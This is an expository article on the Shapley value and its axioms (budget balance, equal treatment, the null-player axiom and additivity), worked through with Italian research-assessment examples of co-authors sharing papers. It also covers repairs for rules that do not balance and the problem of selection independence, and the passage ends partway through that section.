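# Fairness and budget balance in Shapley-based division of credit among contributors who share resources

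## What is divided, and how does the Shapley value divide it?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might split the proceeds. The joint result might be a harvest, the discount on a bulk purchase or a university's research score, and the problem is how to divide it among the members. This is hard when people draw on the same resources, as co-authors do, because several of them could claim the same part of the total.

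The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing credit among contributors. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces it to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral dissertation. Shapley derived it as the only rule that meets a short list of requirements, but calculating it takes only arithmetic.

### Coalitions, worth and orders of joining

The contributors are the people, departments or firms that produce the joint result; game theorists usually call them players or agents. A coalition is any subset of the contributors. Each coalition $S$ has a worth, $v(S)$, which is the best total its members could achieve without the others. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. Contributor $i$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is the rise in worth when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. A division rule takes the worths of all coalitions and returns a share for each contributor.

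Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, notes that describing a coalition by one number assumes its members measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely to one another, as people can with money. Assessment points fit this assumption well enough, since an administrator can credit any fraction of a point to anyone.

An obvious way to divide the total is to let the contributors join one at a time and pay each of them the amount by which the worth rises on their arrival. The trouble is that the payments depend on who comes first. The university lecture notes *The Shapley value* show this with three contributors who achieve nothing alone. Contributors 1 and 2 together achieve 90, contributors 1 and 3 achieve 80, contributors 2 and 3 achieve 70, and all three achieve 120. Three people can join in six different orders:

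| Order of joining | 1 adds | 2 adds | 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 2, then 1, then 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 1, then 3, then 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 3, then 1, then 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 2, then 3, then 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 3, then 2, then 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

Contributor 1 could receive anything from 0 to 90, depending on an order that has nothing to do with merit. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all the orders with equal weight. Here it gives the contributors 45, 40 and 35.

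With $n$ contributors there are $n!$ orders, but many of them produce the same marginal contribution. What contributor $i$ adds depends only on who has already joined, and not on the sequence in which they did so. If the coalition $S$ has joined before $i$, its members can have arrived in $|S|!$ sequences, and the remaining $n - |S| - 1$ people can follow in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ sequences. Collecting the orders in this way gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of contributor $i$, where $N$ is the set of all contributors:

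$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order. For three contributors, it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one member, and 1/3 when $S$ has two. Contributor 1 therefore gets $\tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 90 + \tfrac16 \cdot 80 + \tfrac13 \cdot 50 = 45$, as in the table.

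### Worth as the best assignment

The formula works for any list of worths. Where contributors share resources, the worths come from an allocation game. Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017), in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, build one from a set of contributors and a set of goods, each with a value of zero or more. Each contributor has a list of goods they may claim, and these lists can overlap. Each contributor may receive at most $k$ goods. Goods cannot be split, and each goes to at most one contributor.

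The worth of a coalition is the highest total value that its members can reach under these conditions:

$$v(S) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{i \in S} \; \sum_{g \in \pi(i)} \mathrm{val}(g)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all permitted assignments of goods to the members of $S$, $\pi(i)$ is the set of goods that $i$ receives, and $\mathrm{val}(g)$ is the value of good $g$. The members choose as though nobody outside $S$ existed, so goods that outsiders could also claim remain available to them.

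A small case from Lupia and colleagues has three contributors, here X, Y and Z, and a cap of one good each. Alone, X can reach 3, Y can reach 3, and Z can reach 1. X and Y together reach only 5, because both would use the same good worth 3, and one of them must take a good worth 2 instead. Z's good, worth 1, does not conflict with theirs, so all three together reach 6. X adds 3 when joining before Y and 2 when joining after Y, regardless of when Z joins. Each happens in half of the orders, so X's Shapley value is 2.5. By the same reasoning, Y's is also 2.5, and Z's is 1 because Z always adds 1.

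Each worth is therefore the answer to an optimisation problem, which is to find the assignment with the highest total. Adding up everything on the members' lists would count the shared good twice and ignore the cap. Letting each member take his or her favourites can also miss the highest total, since one person's second choice may be nearly as good as the first while a colleague has nothing else to offer.

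Computer scientists call this search a maximum-weight matching problem. If we draw a line from each contributor to each good on that person's list, the task is to pick the most valuable set of lines that gives no good to two people. Greco and Scarcello (2014), in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, handle caps above one by replacing a contributor who may receive three goods with three clones who may receive one each. Standard algorithms then find the best assignment quickly, even for large groups. The difficulty is the number of coalitions, because a group of $n$ contributors has $2^n$ of them, each with its own matching problem. For a university with 1,000 researchers, that number has 302 digits.

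The idea of measuring a coalition by its best assignment goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin. *Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits him with modelling the division of resources as a cooperative game. An example in the same paper shows how far a Shapley value can be from what a person actually receives. A funding agency has 200,000 dollars for five proposals, each of which can use at most 100,000. The proposals yield 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of value per dollar. Unlike a paper, money can be split, but a coalition's worth is still the value of its best assignment, which here means fully funding its two best proposals. For all five proposals together, that is 1,310 thousand units of value.

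| Proposal | Value per dollar | Funding in the best assignment (thousands) | Shapley value (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 856.7 |
| B | 3.1 | 100 | 166.7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 156.7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 90 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Proposal E gets no money in the best assignment, yet its Shapley value is 40. E adds 100 if it joins first or second, when there is still money for it, and nothing if it joins later, because two better proposals have already used up the budget. It joins first or second in two fifths of the possible orders, so it adds 40 on average. Proposals B and C are almost equally productive and have almost equal Shapley values, although the best assignment funds B in full and C not at all.

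Grant money cannot move between proposals after the award, so Bei and colleagues use the Shapley value in that setting as a benchmark to approximate. When a score is divided instead, the Shapley values can be used directly as the shares.

### Two researchers and seven papers

Research assessment fits the allocation game closely. The contributors are researchers, the goods are papers, a paper appears on the list of each of its authors, and the assessment rules set the cap. Greco and Scarcello, in *Un metodo fair per la valutazione di singoli, gruppi e dipartimenti*, explain the method to Italian academics with a case of two researchers, A and B, who work in different departments of one university. Each may submit three papers to the VQR, Italy's national research assessment, which in this example scores an excellent paper 1, a good paper 0.8 and a paper of limited quality 0. Between them they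 have written seven:

| Paper | Authors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 1 |
| P2 | A | 1 |
| P3 | A | 0.8 |
| P4 | A and B | 1 |
| P5 | B | 0.8 |
| P6 | B | 0.8 |
| P7 | B | 0 |

If the university employed only A, it could choose among P1, P2, P3 and P4. With three places, it would submit the three papers worth 1, so $v(A) = 3$. If it employed only B, it would submit P4, P5 and P6, so $v(B) = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$.

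With both researchers, the university can submit six of the seven papers, and it does best to leave out P7, which is worth nothing. The only way to do this is for A to submit P1, P2 and P3 and B to submit P4, P5 and P6, which gives a total of $v(A,B) = 2.8 + 2.6 = 5.4$. If A kept the joint paper, P4, A's three papers would be worth 3, but B would have to submit P7 and the university would score only 4.6. Giving P4 to B therefore lowers A's score by 0.2 and raises the university's by 0.8.

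The separate worths, 3 and 2.6, add up to 5.6, which is 0.2 more than the two can reach together. This is because each counts P4 when working alone, but only one can submit it when both are present. Lupia and colleagues note that in every allocation game, two separate groups are worth at least as much apart as together, since each group could keep its part of the joint assignment on its own.

Two people can join in only two orders. If A joins first, A adds 3 and B adds $5.4 - 3 = 2.4$. If B joins first, B adds 2.6 and A adds $5.4 - 2.6 = 2.8$. The averages are the Shapley values:

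$$\phi_A = \tfrac12 (3 + 2.8) = 2.9 \qquad\qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12 (2.6 + 2.4) = 2.5$$

Greco and Scarcello also read the result paper by paper. A is sure of 2 from P1 and P2, and B is sure of 1.6 from P5 and P6. The other two papers, P4 and P3, are worth 1 and 0.8, and each researcher gets half of that total, or 0.9. B gets a share of P3, even though A wrote it alone, because A would not have submitted it without B there to submit P4.

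Scoring each researcher on the papers they formally submitted would give A 2.8 and B 2.6. Compared with the Shapley value, A would lose 0.1 and B would gain 0.1, because A handed over a paper for the good of the university.

Greco and Scarcello (2014) also consider a stricter measure, in which a coalition is worth only what the total would lose without it, and prove that it gives the same Shapley values as the first measure in every allocation game. The stricter measure addresses the concern that $v(A) = 3$ may seem too generous, since it credits A with a paper that B also wrote. Under the stricter measure, A is worth $5.4 - 2.6 = 2.8$ and B is worth $5.4 - 3 = 2.4$. A then adds 2.8 when joining first and $5.4 - 2.4 = 3$ when joining second, so the average is still 2.9.

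Any rule for dividing such a total should meet two basic requirements. Budget balance means that the shares add up exactly to the worth of the whole group, as 2.9 and 2.5 add up to 5.4. Equal treatment means that two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The selection problem arises when a group, unlike A and B, has several optimal selections, meaning different sets of goods with the same highest total. A rule that scores people on the goods selected can then give the same person different scores depending on which selection is used.

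## What do budget balance and equal treatment require?

A division rule has to give shares for every possible list of worths, so both requirements are conditions on all games at once. Write $\phi_i(v)$ for the share that a rule gives contributor $i$ when $v$ lists the worths. Budget balance requires

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) \quad \text{for every game } v.$$

Budget balance excludes rules that allocate more than the group produced or leave part of the total unallocated. A rule must balance in every game to meet this requirement.

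Equal treatment compares two people at a time. Contributors $i$ and $j$ are equal in a game $v$ if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\},$$

and a rule meets the requirement if $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ whenever this holds. In a group of three, checking it takes two comparisons: $i$ alone against $j$ alone, and each of them beside the third person. In a group of 20 it takes 262,144, one for each coalition that the other 18 can form.

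Two people with the same solo score are not necessarily equal. Suppose F alone wrote a paper worth 1, G and H together wrote another worth 1, and the cap leaves room for everything. F and G can each reach 1 alone, but adding F to H raises the worth from 1 to 2, while adding G to H leaves it at 1. A rule may therefore give F and G different credit. The Shapley value gives 1 to F and 1/2 each to G and H. Two people who have never worked together can still be equal, for instance if each wrote one solo paper of the same value.

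Equal treatment rules out using seniority, alphabetical order or the name on the submission form to distinguish between equal contributors. Many textbooks state a stronger condition, symmetry, which requires that shares move with the labels when contributors are relabelled. Béal and Navarro (2020) point out in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies* that symmetry implies equal treatment, but not the reverse.

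### One paper, three co-authors

Suppose three people wrote one paper worth 1 and have nothing else to submit. Any of them could submit it without the others, so every non-empty coalition is worth 1. The three are interchangeable, so equal treatment requires equal shares, and budget balance then makes each share 1/3. Several natural rules give different shares.

| Rule | Shares | Sum | Budget balance | Equal treatment |
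|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit (worth alone) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | fails | holds |
| Last-in marginal contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | fails | holds |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | fails | holds |
| All credit to the formal submitter | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | holds | fails |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | holds | holds |

Giving each of the three people full credit counts the paper three times. The last-in rule gives each person $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the amount by which the total would fall if that person alone were absent. Here that amount is zero for everyone, because the other two could still submit the paper, so nobody gets credit for a paper worth 1.

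The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of voting power, uses the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but weights them differently. It takes the plain average over all the coalitions that the others could form:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

With three co-authors, each one's two colleagues can form four coalitions, counting the empty one, and the co-author adds 1 only to the empty one. The Banzhaf value averages over the four coalitions and gives each co-author 1/4, while the Shapley value gives the empty coalition a weight of 1/3, so each co-author receives 1/3. As the author list grows, the Banzhaf shares add up to a smaller fraction of the paper's value. With ten co-authors, each receives 1/512, and together they receive about 2 per cent.

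The last-in rule can also pay out too much. *The Shapley value* considers a group whose members achieve 1 together and nothing if anyone is missing. Each person's last-in contribution is then 1, but there is only 1 to divide among them. With three people, full credit gives everyone 0 and the last-in rule gives everyone 1, the reverse of what they give the co-authors. The two games describe the same situation. Under Greco and Scarcello's stricter measure, which counts only what the total would lose without a coalition, one or two of the co-authors are worth nothing and all three are worth 1. Each co-author's Shapley value is 1/3 under both measures.

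### Rules that pass both tests

Budget balance and equal treatment determine the division in the co-authors' game only because all the co-authors are equal. When contributors differ, many rules satisfy both requirements. The simplest is equal division, which gives each of the $n$ contributors $v(N)/n$. These shares sum to $v(N)$, and equal contributors receive the same share because everyone does.

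Béal and Navarro list two more rules. Equal surplus division gives each person what they could achieve alone, then divides any surplus or shortfall equally. The solidarity value follows the Shapley formula but replaces a person's own marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all its members, so weaker members gain from stronger ones. The case of X, Y and Z, who could reach 3, 3 and 1 alone and 6 together, shows how much these rules can differ.

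| Rule | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Solidarity value | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Equal surplus division | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 6 |

All four rules give X and Y equal shares, and each rule's shares add up to 6. The rules differ in how much less they give Z, which neither requirement determines. We need further conditions to arrive at the Shapley value.

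The usual choice is two more axioms. A contributor is null if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, as with a researcher whose only papers score 0. The null-player axiom gives such a person a share of 0. Additivity concerns two games with the same contributors. If $v + w$ is the game in which each coalition's worth is the sum of its worths in $v$ and $w$, then

$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w).$$

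If a university assesses articles in one exercise and patents in another, each with its own cap, then by additivity each contributor gets the same total credit whether the university divides the two results separately or adds them first. Additivity does not apply so simply when one cap covers both, because articles and patents then compete for places and their worths can no longer simply be added.

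Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter because his efficiency axiom implies both budget balance and the null-player axiom. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, it applies to any coalition $T$ whose members account for all the worth, meaning that $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$. Their shares must add up to $v(T)$. Taking $T$ to be the whole group gives budget balance. The null-player axiom follows because if $T$ accounts for all the worth, so does $T$ with a null contributor added. Both sets of shares add up to the same amount, so the null contributor's share is 0.

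### The uniqueness proof

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies budget balance, equal treatment, the null-player axiom and additivity. The proof breaks every game into unanimity games, for which the axioms allow only one division. For a coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition.

**Step 1** divides a single piece, $c\,u_T$. Players outside $T$ never change a coalition's worth, so the null-player axiom gives them 0. A coalition that lacks any member of $T$ is worth nothing, so the members of $T$ are interchangeable and equal treatment gives them equal shares. Budget balance makes the shares add up to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

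**Step 2: break up the game.** Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, in exactly one way:

$$v = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T)\, u_T, \qquad \Delta(S) = v(S) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq S} \Delta(T)$$

The Harsanyi dividend $\Delta(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the worth of $S$ minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. We can calculate the dividends in order of coalition size, starting with single people.

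**Step 3: add the pieces.** By additivity, a contributor's share of $v$ is the sum of their shares of the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

No choice remains at any point, so at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms.

For the three co-authors, each person has a dividend of 1, each pair has $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, and the trio has $1 - 3 + 3 = 1$. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives each co-author $1 - 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3$. For researchers A and B, the dividends are 3 for A, 2.6 for B and $-0.2$ for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally again gives A 2.9 and B 2.5.

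The Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. In any order of joining, the contributors' marginal contributions add up to $v(N)$, so their averages over all orders do too. Swapping two equal contributors in every order swaps their marginal contributions but leaves the set of orders unchanged, so their averages are equal. A null contributor adds 0 in every order, so its average is 0. Each marginal contribution in $v + w$ is the sum of those in $v$ and $w$, so the averages add in the same way.

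Béal and Navarro show that each axiom is needed by giving rules that fail only one of them. Paying everyone nothing fails only budget balance, and equal division fails only the null-player axiom. Paying each person their marginal contribution in one fixed order fails only equal treatment, which weighted Shapley values also violate by design. Using the Shapley value when the game has a null contributor, and equal division when it doesn't, fails only additivity.

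The proof uses only part of the equal treatment axiom. Step 1 applies it only to members of $T$ in the game $c\,u_T$, where nothing gets produced if any one of them is missing. Béal and Navarro call such people necessary and prove that the theorem still holds if the axiom requires equal treatment only of necessary contributors. This weaker axiom still leads to 1/3 for each co-author, even though none of them is necessary, as any one can submit the paper alone. This is because additivity carries the equality over from other games.

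Those other games raise a difficulty for research assessment. In a unanimity game for two people, they are worth nothing apart and 1 together. That cannot happen in an allocation game, where groups never lose by staying apart, so a rule designed only for allocation games does not cover the games in the proof. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms fix the shares in one game even if they are imposed only on the games that result from adding and subtracting that game's own subgames. Some of these may still be games that no collection of papers could produce.

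When no cap binds, a direct argument uses only allocation games. The worth of a coalition is then the total value of all papers with at least one author in it, so the game is a sum of one-paper games like that of the three co-authors. In each one-paper game, non-authors are null players and get nothing, while the authors are equal, so budget balance gives each of them the paper's value divided by the number of authors. By additivity, each person's credit in the full game is the sum of these shares. The argument fails when a cap binds, because people then have to choose between papers and the one-paper games no longer add up to the full game.

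### The case against the null-player axiom

Equal division satisfies all four axioms except the one about null players, as Dimitrov and Sun (2025) point out in *Blend-in fairness and equal split*. The choice between equal division and the Shapley value therefore depends on whether contributors who add nothing should get 0. Call a contributor nullifying if every coalition that includes them is worth 0. In *Null or Nullifying Players*, van den Brink (2007) shows that if we replace the null-player axiom with the condition that nullifying contributors get 0, and keep the other three axioms, equal division is the only rule left.

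Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, object that the null-player axiom bases shares only on measured productivity, when need or group membership might also count. The axiom would, for example, exclude unemployed people from any share of national income. They propose a weaker condition, which applies when a person is null in two games and the whole group's worth is the same in both. Adding either game to a third must then have the same effect on that person's share. Null contributors may gain when the group does better, but their shares must not depend on how the others produced the gain.

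With budget balance, equal treatment and linearity (additivity plus proportional scaling), this condition admits exactly the rules

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{v(N)}{n} + (1 - \alpha)\,\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}(v)$$

for any real number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1/2$, X, Y and Z get 2.25, 2.25 and 1.5. The condition also admits values of $\alpha$ below 0, which are harder to defend, since a null contributor would then owe the group money whenever the total is positive.

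Mixtures of this kind match how people divide money when asked. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2019) showed participants the worth of every coalition of three recipients and asked them to split the total, which did not affect their own pay. On average, their choices were consistent with equal treatment and additivity but clearly violated the null-player axiom. A mixture with a weight of about 37 per cent on the Shapley value explained over 97 per cent of the variation in average choices, and it described 93 per cent of participants better than the two rival rules tested.

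In another version, the recipients were three musicians who earn 900 dollars as a trio, 800, 600 or 400 dollars as the three possible duos, and nothing as soloists. The Shapley value gives them 400, 300 and 200 dollars. The weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large as in the earlier version, which corresponds to roughly 355, 300 and 245 dollars. These are judgements about small groups and sums of money, and a university dividing assessment points might have reasons to give none to a member who contributes nothing. But the judgements suggest that many colleagues will think a member with a score of 0 has been treated harshly, even when the score is calculated correctly.

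### Two other routes to the Shapley value

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and Young (1985) does without it in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*. Young instead requires that a person's share not fall when the game changes so that their marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only symmetric, budget-balanced rule that meets this requirement.

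Applied in both directions, the principle implies that a person with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both. In other words, the share depends on that person's marginal contributions and on nothing else. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that the proof uses only this consequence. Its argument is easiest to follow for a rule that covers all games:

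1. In the game where every coalition is worth 0, all contributors are equal and the total is 0, so everyone gets 0. A null contributor in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, namely zeros, and therefore also gets 0. The null-player axiom has become a result.
2. If a game consists of a single unanimity piece $c\,u_T$, the argument of Shapley's Step 1 applies, and the shares are the Shapley value.
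3. Suppose the claim holds for games with up to $k$ pieces, and take a game with $k + 1$. Let $R$ be the set of people who belong to the coalition $T$ of every piece. Anyone outside $R$ is null in at least one piece. Deleting the pieces in which that person is null leaves their marginal contributions unchanged and the game with $k$ pieces or fewer, so their share is already the Shapley value.
4. The members of $R$ are equal to one another. They must split what remains equally, and since the Shapley value does the same, the two rules agree for them too.

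Young carries out the induction within superadditive games, in which two groups are worth at least as much together as apart. The proof works equally well for the opposite class, which includes allocation games and is obtained by reversing the sign of every worth. Young describes the condition on marginal contributions as "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself", where the dummy axiom is another name for the null-player axiom.

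Equal division fails Young's test, which matters for assessment. Suppose Z's paper turns out to be worth 4 instead of 1. X's marginal contributions don't change, so X's Shapley value remains 2.5. Under equal division, however, X's share rises from 2 to 3 because Z's paper is worth more.

René van den Brink replaced equal treatment and additivity with one axiom, which he calls fairness. It requires that if we add to a game another game in which $i$ and $j$ are equal, their shares change by the same amount. Suppose A and B, with shares of 2.9 and 2.5, also take part in a separate exercise where their only paper is a joint one worth 1. Each must gain the same amount, and budget balance makes that 0.5. *An axiomatization of the Shapley value using a fairness property* (van den Brink, 2002) shows that only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom, budget balance and the null-player axiom together.

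Fairness follows from the older axioms of additivity and equal treatment. By additivity, each person's share changes by their share of the added game, and by equal treatment those changes are the same for two people who are equal in that game. Conversely, fairness and the null-player axiom imply equal treatment. In the game where every coalition is worth 0, the null-player axiom gives everyone nothing. If we add any game in which $i$ and $j$ are equal, fairness requires their shares to change from 0 by the same amount, so they receive equal shares of that game.

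van den Brink also proves the result for simple games, in which a coalition either succeeds or fails and is worth 1 or 0. The game of the three co-authors is one of these. Additivity is awkward in that setting, since adding two simple games can produce a coalition worth 2. *ESENSC* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, reviews a close relative of van den Brink's axiom. Under it, the difference between two people's shares depends only on the differences between their marginal contributions. With budget balance and the null-player axiom, this too yields only the Shapley value.

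### Equal in what sense?

Equal treatment gives the same share to contributors who are interchangeable in the worths, which reflect only what the modeller included. Suppose one of the three co-authors designed the study, ran it and wrote the paper, while the other two commented on a draft. If the model records only who is an author, any of the three can submit the paper, so every non-empty coalition has worth 1 and equal treatment gives the lead author the same 1/3 share as the others.

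Many researchers would reject that result and the axiom that treats these people as equals. The usual reply is that the worths are wrong and should reflect any extra contribution by the lead author. Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953, republished online in 2009) assumes that games are "adequately represented by their characteristic functions", which are the lists of worths. Suppose the lead author would have written a paper worth 0.8 alone, 0.9 with one helper and 1 with both, and the helpers would have written nothing without the lead. The lead author adds 0.8, 0.9 or 1 when joining first, second or third, for an average of 0.9. Each helper adds 0.1 when joining after the lead author and nothing when joining before, for an average of 0.05. The same axioms now give shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

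The reply is sound, but it requires someone to supply the new worths. Three co-authors need seven numbers and ten need 1,023, and nearly all of these are guesses about papers that nobody wrote. The reply also makes equal treatment very hard to refute, because any apparent counterexample can be blamed on the worths. The axiom constrains how credit is divided only once people agree on what the worths should measure.

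In an allocation game, a group's worth measures what the group could submit. The lead author and the minor co-authors are interchangeable here, because the university gets the same score through any of them. An institution that wants to divide a submission total can therefore defend giving each of them 1/3, but these shares don't measure who did the research.

De Clippel and Rozen tested whether the source of the worths affects how people divide money. In one treatment, the recipients' performance on a quiz determined the worths, and in another the experimenters assigned the same worths at random. Participants divided the money in very similar ways in both treatments. But they did not know how hard the quiz was or how performance translated into worths, and de Clippel and Rozen suggest that many may have attributed the earned worths to luck. The experiment therefore gives only weak support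 to the view that the worths contain everything relevant to the division.

### Repairing a rule that does not balance

A rule can be attractive for other reasons and still fail to balance, and there are two standard ways to correct it. If the rule starts by giving contributor $i$ the amount $f_i$, the additive repair spreads the surplus or shortfall equally, and the proportional repair scales every share by the same factor:

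$$f_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_k f_k\Bigr) \qquad\qquad f_i \cdot \frac{v(N)}{\sum_k f_k}$$

Neither repair changes a rule that already balances. For the three co-authors, the additive repair turns full credit, the last-in rule and the Banzhaf value into 1/3 each. Scaling does the same for full credit and the Banzhaf value, but it can't repair the last-in rule, whose shares are all 0. The differences become clearer if a fourth colleague, D, joins the group with no papers.

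| Starting rule | Start: each co-author, D | After the additive repair | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| Last-in | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | undefined |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4, 0 | 5/16, 1/16 | 1/3, 0 |

The additive repair breaks the null-player axiom because D contributes nothing but ends up with a nonzero score. Applying the repair to full credit leaves D owing half a point because other people counted the paper three times. Applying it to the Banzhaf value gives D a sixteenth of a point.

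Scaling keeps D at 0 but gives up additivity. The course notes *Surplus Division* describe Teresa, who earns 50 alone, and David, who earns 100 alone. Together they earn 210. Starting from their solo earnings, scaling gives them 70 and 140, and the additive repair gives them 80 and 130. If they add a second project in which Teresa earns 100 alone, David earns 50 alone and they earn 150 together, both repairs give each of them their solo earnings from that project. Scaling therefore gives Teresa $70 + 100 = 170$ over the two projects. If they pool the projects before dividing, each has 150 alone and the total is 360, so scaling gives Teresa 180. The additive repair gives her 180 either way.

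The same notes show another weakness of scaling when people share a cost. Two office-mates, Teresa and David, each need an internet link, and connecting both costs an extra amount on top of their separate costs. As Teresa's own cost falls towards zero, scaling shifts the entire extra charge to David, although it arises only because both want a connection. Splitting the extra charge equally avoids this. Scaling also fails in practice in Italy's research assessment.

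Is there any reason to consider only these two repairs? Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, answer this by studying the repairs themselves. They define an efficient extension operator as a procedure that takes any division rule and returns one that balances, and they impose conditions on the procedure:

- If the starting rule always gives two people the same share, the repaired rule must do so too.
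- If two starting rules give a person the same share in some game and hand out the same total there, the person must end up with the same repaired share.
- Under any one starting rule, a person's repaired share may depend only on the initial share and on the gap $v(N) - \sum_k f_k$.

Only the additive repair meets all three conditions. If the last condition uses the ratio $v(N) / \sum_k f_k$ instead of the gap, only scaling meets all three, provided the initial shares have a positive sum.

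The example of A and B shows why. Full credit gives A 3 and B 2.6, but the total is 5.4, so the gap is $-0.2$. Under the last two conditions, A's repaired share depends only on the numbers 3 and $-0.2$, whatever the starting rule and the game. Suppose another rule starts everyone at 3 in every game, and A and B play a game with a total of 5.8. The gap is again $-0.2$. Because A and B start with equal shares, they must finish with equal shares, and balance makes each share 2.9. A must therefore also get 2.9 in the original game, which is 3 minus half of 0.2. If the conditions use the ratio instead of the gap, the same reasoning gives A $3 \times 5.4/5.6$, or about 2.89.

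The theorem does not determine which repair to use. The choice is the additive repair if the size of the gap matters and scaling if the percentage matters. The first two conditions also allow blends of the two repairs. Funaki and colleagues add that in games where a network limits who can cooperate, some fairness conditions are incompatible with budget balance, so no repair could preserve them.

They also discuss theorists who, when groups would achieve more by working separately, want the shares to add up to the best total that separate groups could reach, which may exceed $v(N)$. This would be a mistake for allocation games. The three co-authors' individual worths add up to 3, but only because the same paper is counted three times. There is only one paper to submit, so the right total is $v(N) = 1$.

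Neither repair helps with the rule that gives all the credit to the formal submitter. Its shares of 1, 0 and 0 already add up to 1, so both repairs leave them unchanged.

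## Why can two equally good selections give a person different scores?

Scoring people on the goods formally assigned to them satisfies budget balance. But the group cares only about the total, and several assignments can reach the same highest total while dividing it differently among the members.

Greco and Scarcello give an example with two agents, a1 and a2, who choose among eight goods and may receive three each. The highest possible total is 51. One optimal allocation gives a1 goods worth 25 and a2 goods worth 26, and another gives a1 26 and a2 25. Whoever runs the group has no reason to prefer either allocation, but each agent prefers the one that gives them 26. The agent who gets 25 can fairly complain that nothing about their work explains the lower score.

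The Shapley value gives each agent 25.5. Either agent alone could get 26 from the selected goods, so each adds 26 when joining first and 25 when joining second.

A rule is selection independent if no one's share depends on which optimal selection the group made or on who formally received which good. Lupia and colleagues call this requirement fairness, but it is different from van den Brink's axiom of the same name.

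A good rule needs selection independence, but its scores must also reflect what each person contributed. Equal division is selection-independent, since it depends only on the total, but it fails Young's test because people gain when only a colleague's paper improves.

### Who submits the joint paper

Two optimal allocations can differ in who submits a given paper or in which papers the group submits, and the choice between them can be arbitrary. In their Italian summary, Greco and Scarcello require that scores not depend on either decision, but they treat these as separate requirements, and a rule can meet one without meeting the other.

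Suppose two co-authors have written two papers together, worth 1 and 0.4, and each may submit one. The university submits both papers and scores 1.4. If each co-author is credited with the paper they submit, one gets 1 and the other 0.4, and their scores switch if they swap papers. If each person's score is instead the average value of all the submitted papers they wrote, both get 0.7 regardless of who submits which paper.

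Greco and Scarcello describe a harsher conflict that they say occurs in practice. Two researchers have written one excellent paper together, and their other papers are of limited quality. Only one of them gets credit for the excellent paper. Greco and Scarcello suspect that most universities did not select papers centrally. If so, seniority or academic politics could decide who submitted a joint paper, and the scores would partly reflect rank.

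### Which papers go in

Averaging fails when the group has to choose between papers. In Greco and Scarcello's example, three researchers, X, Y and Z (not the earlier trio), must each submit three papers. X and Z have each written three excellent papers alone. Y has two solo papers and two joint papers of limited quality, one with X and one with Z.

Y needs a third paper and can submit either joint one. Both are worth 0, so the university's total is the same. The effect on Y's colleagues is not:

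| Y's third paper | X's average | Z's average |
|---|---|---|
| The one written with X | 0.75 | 1 |
| The one written with Z | 1 | 0.75 |

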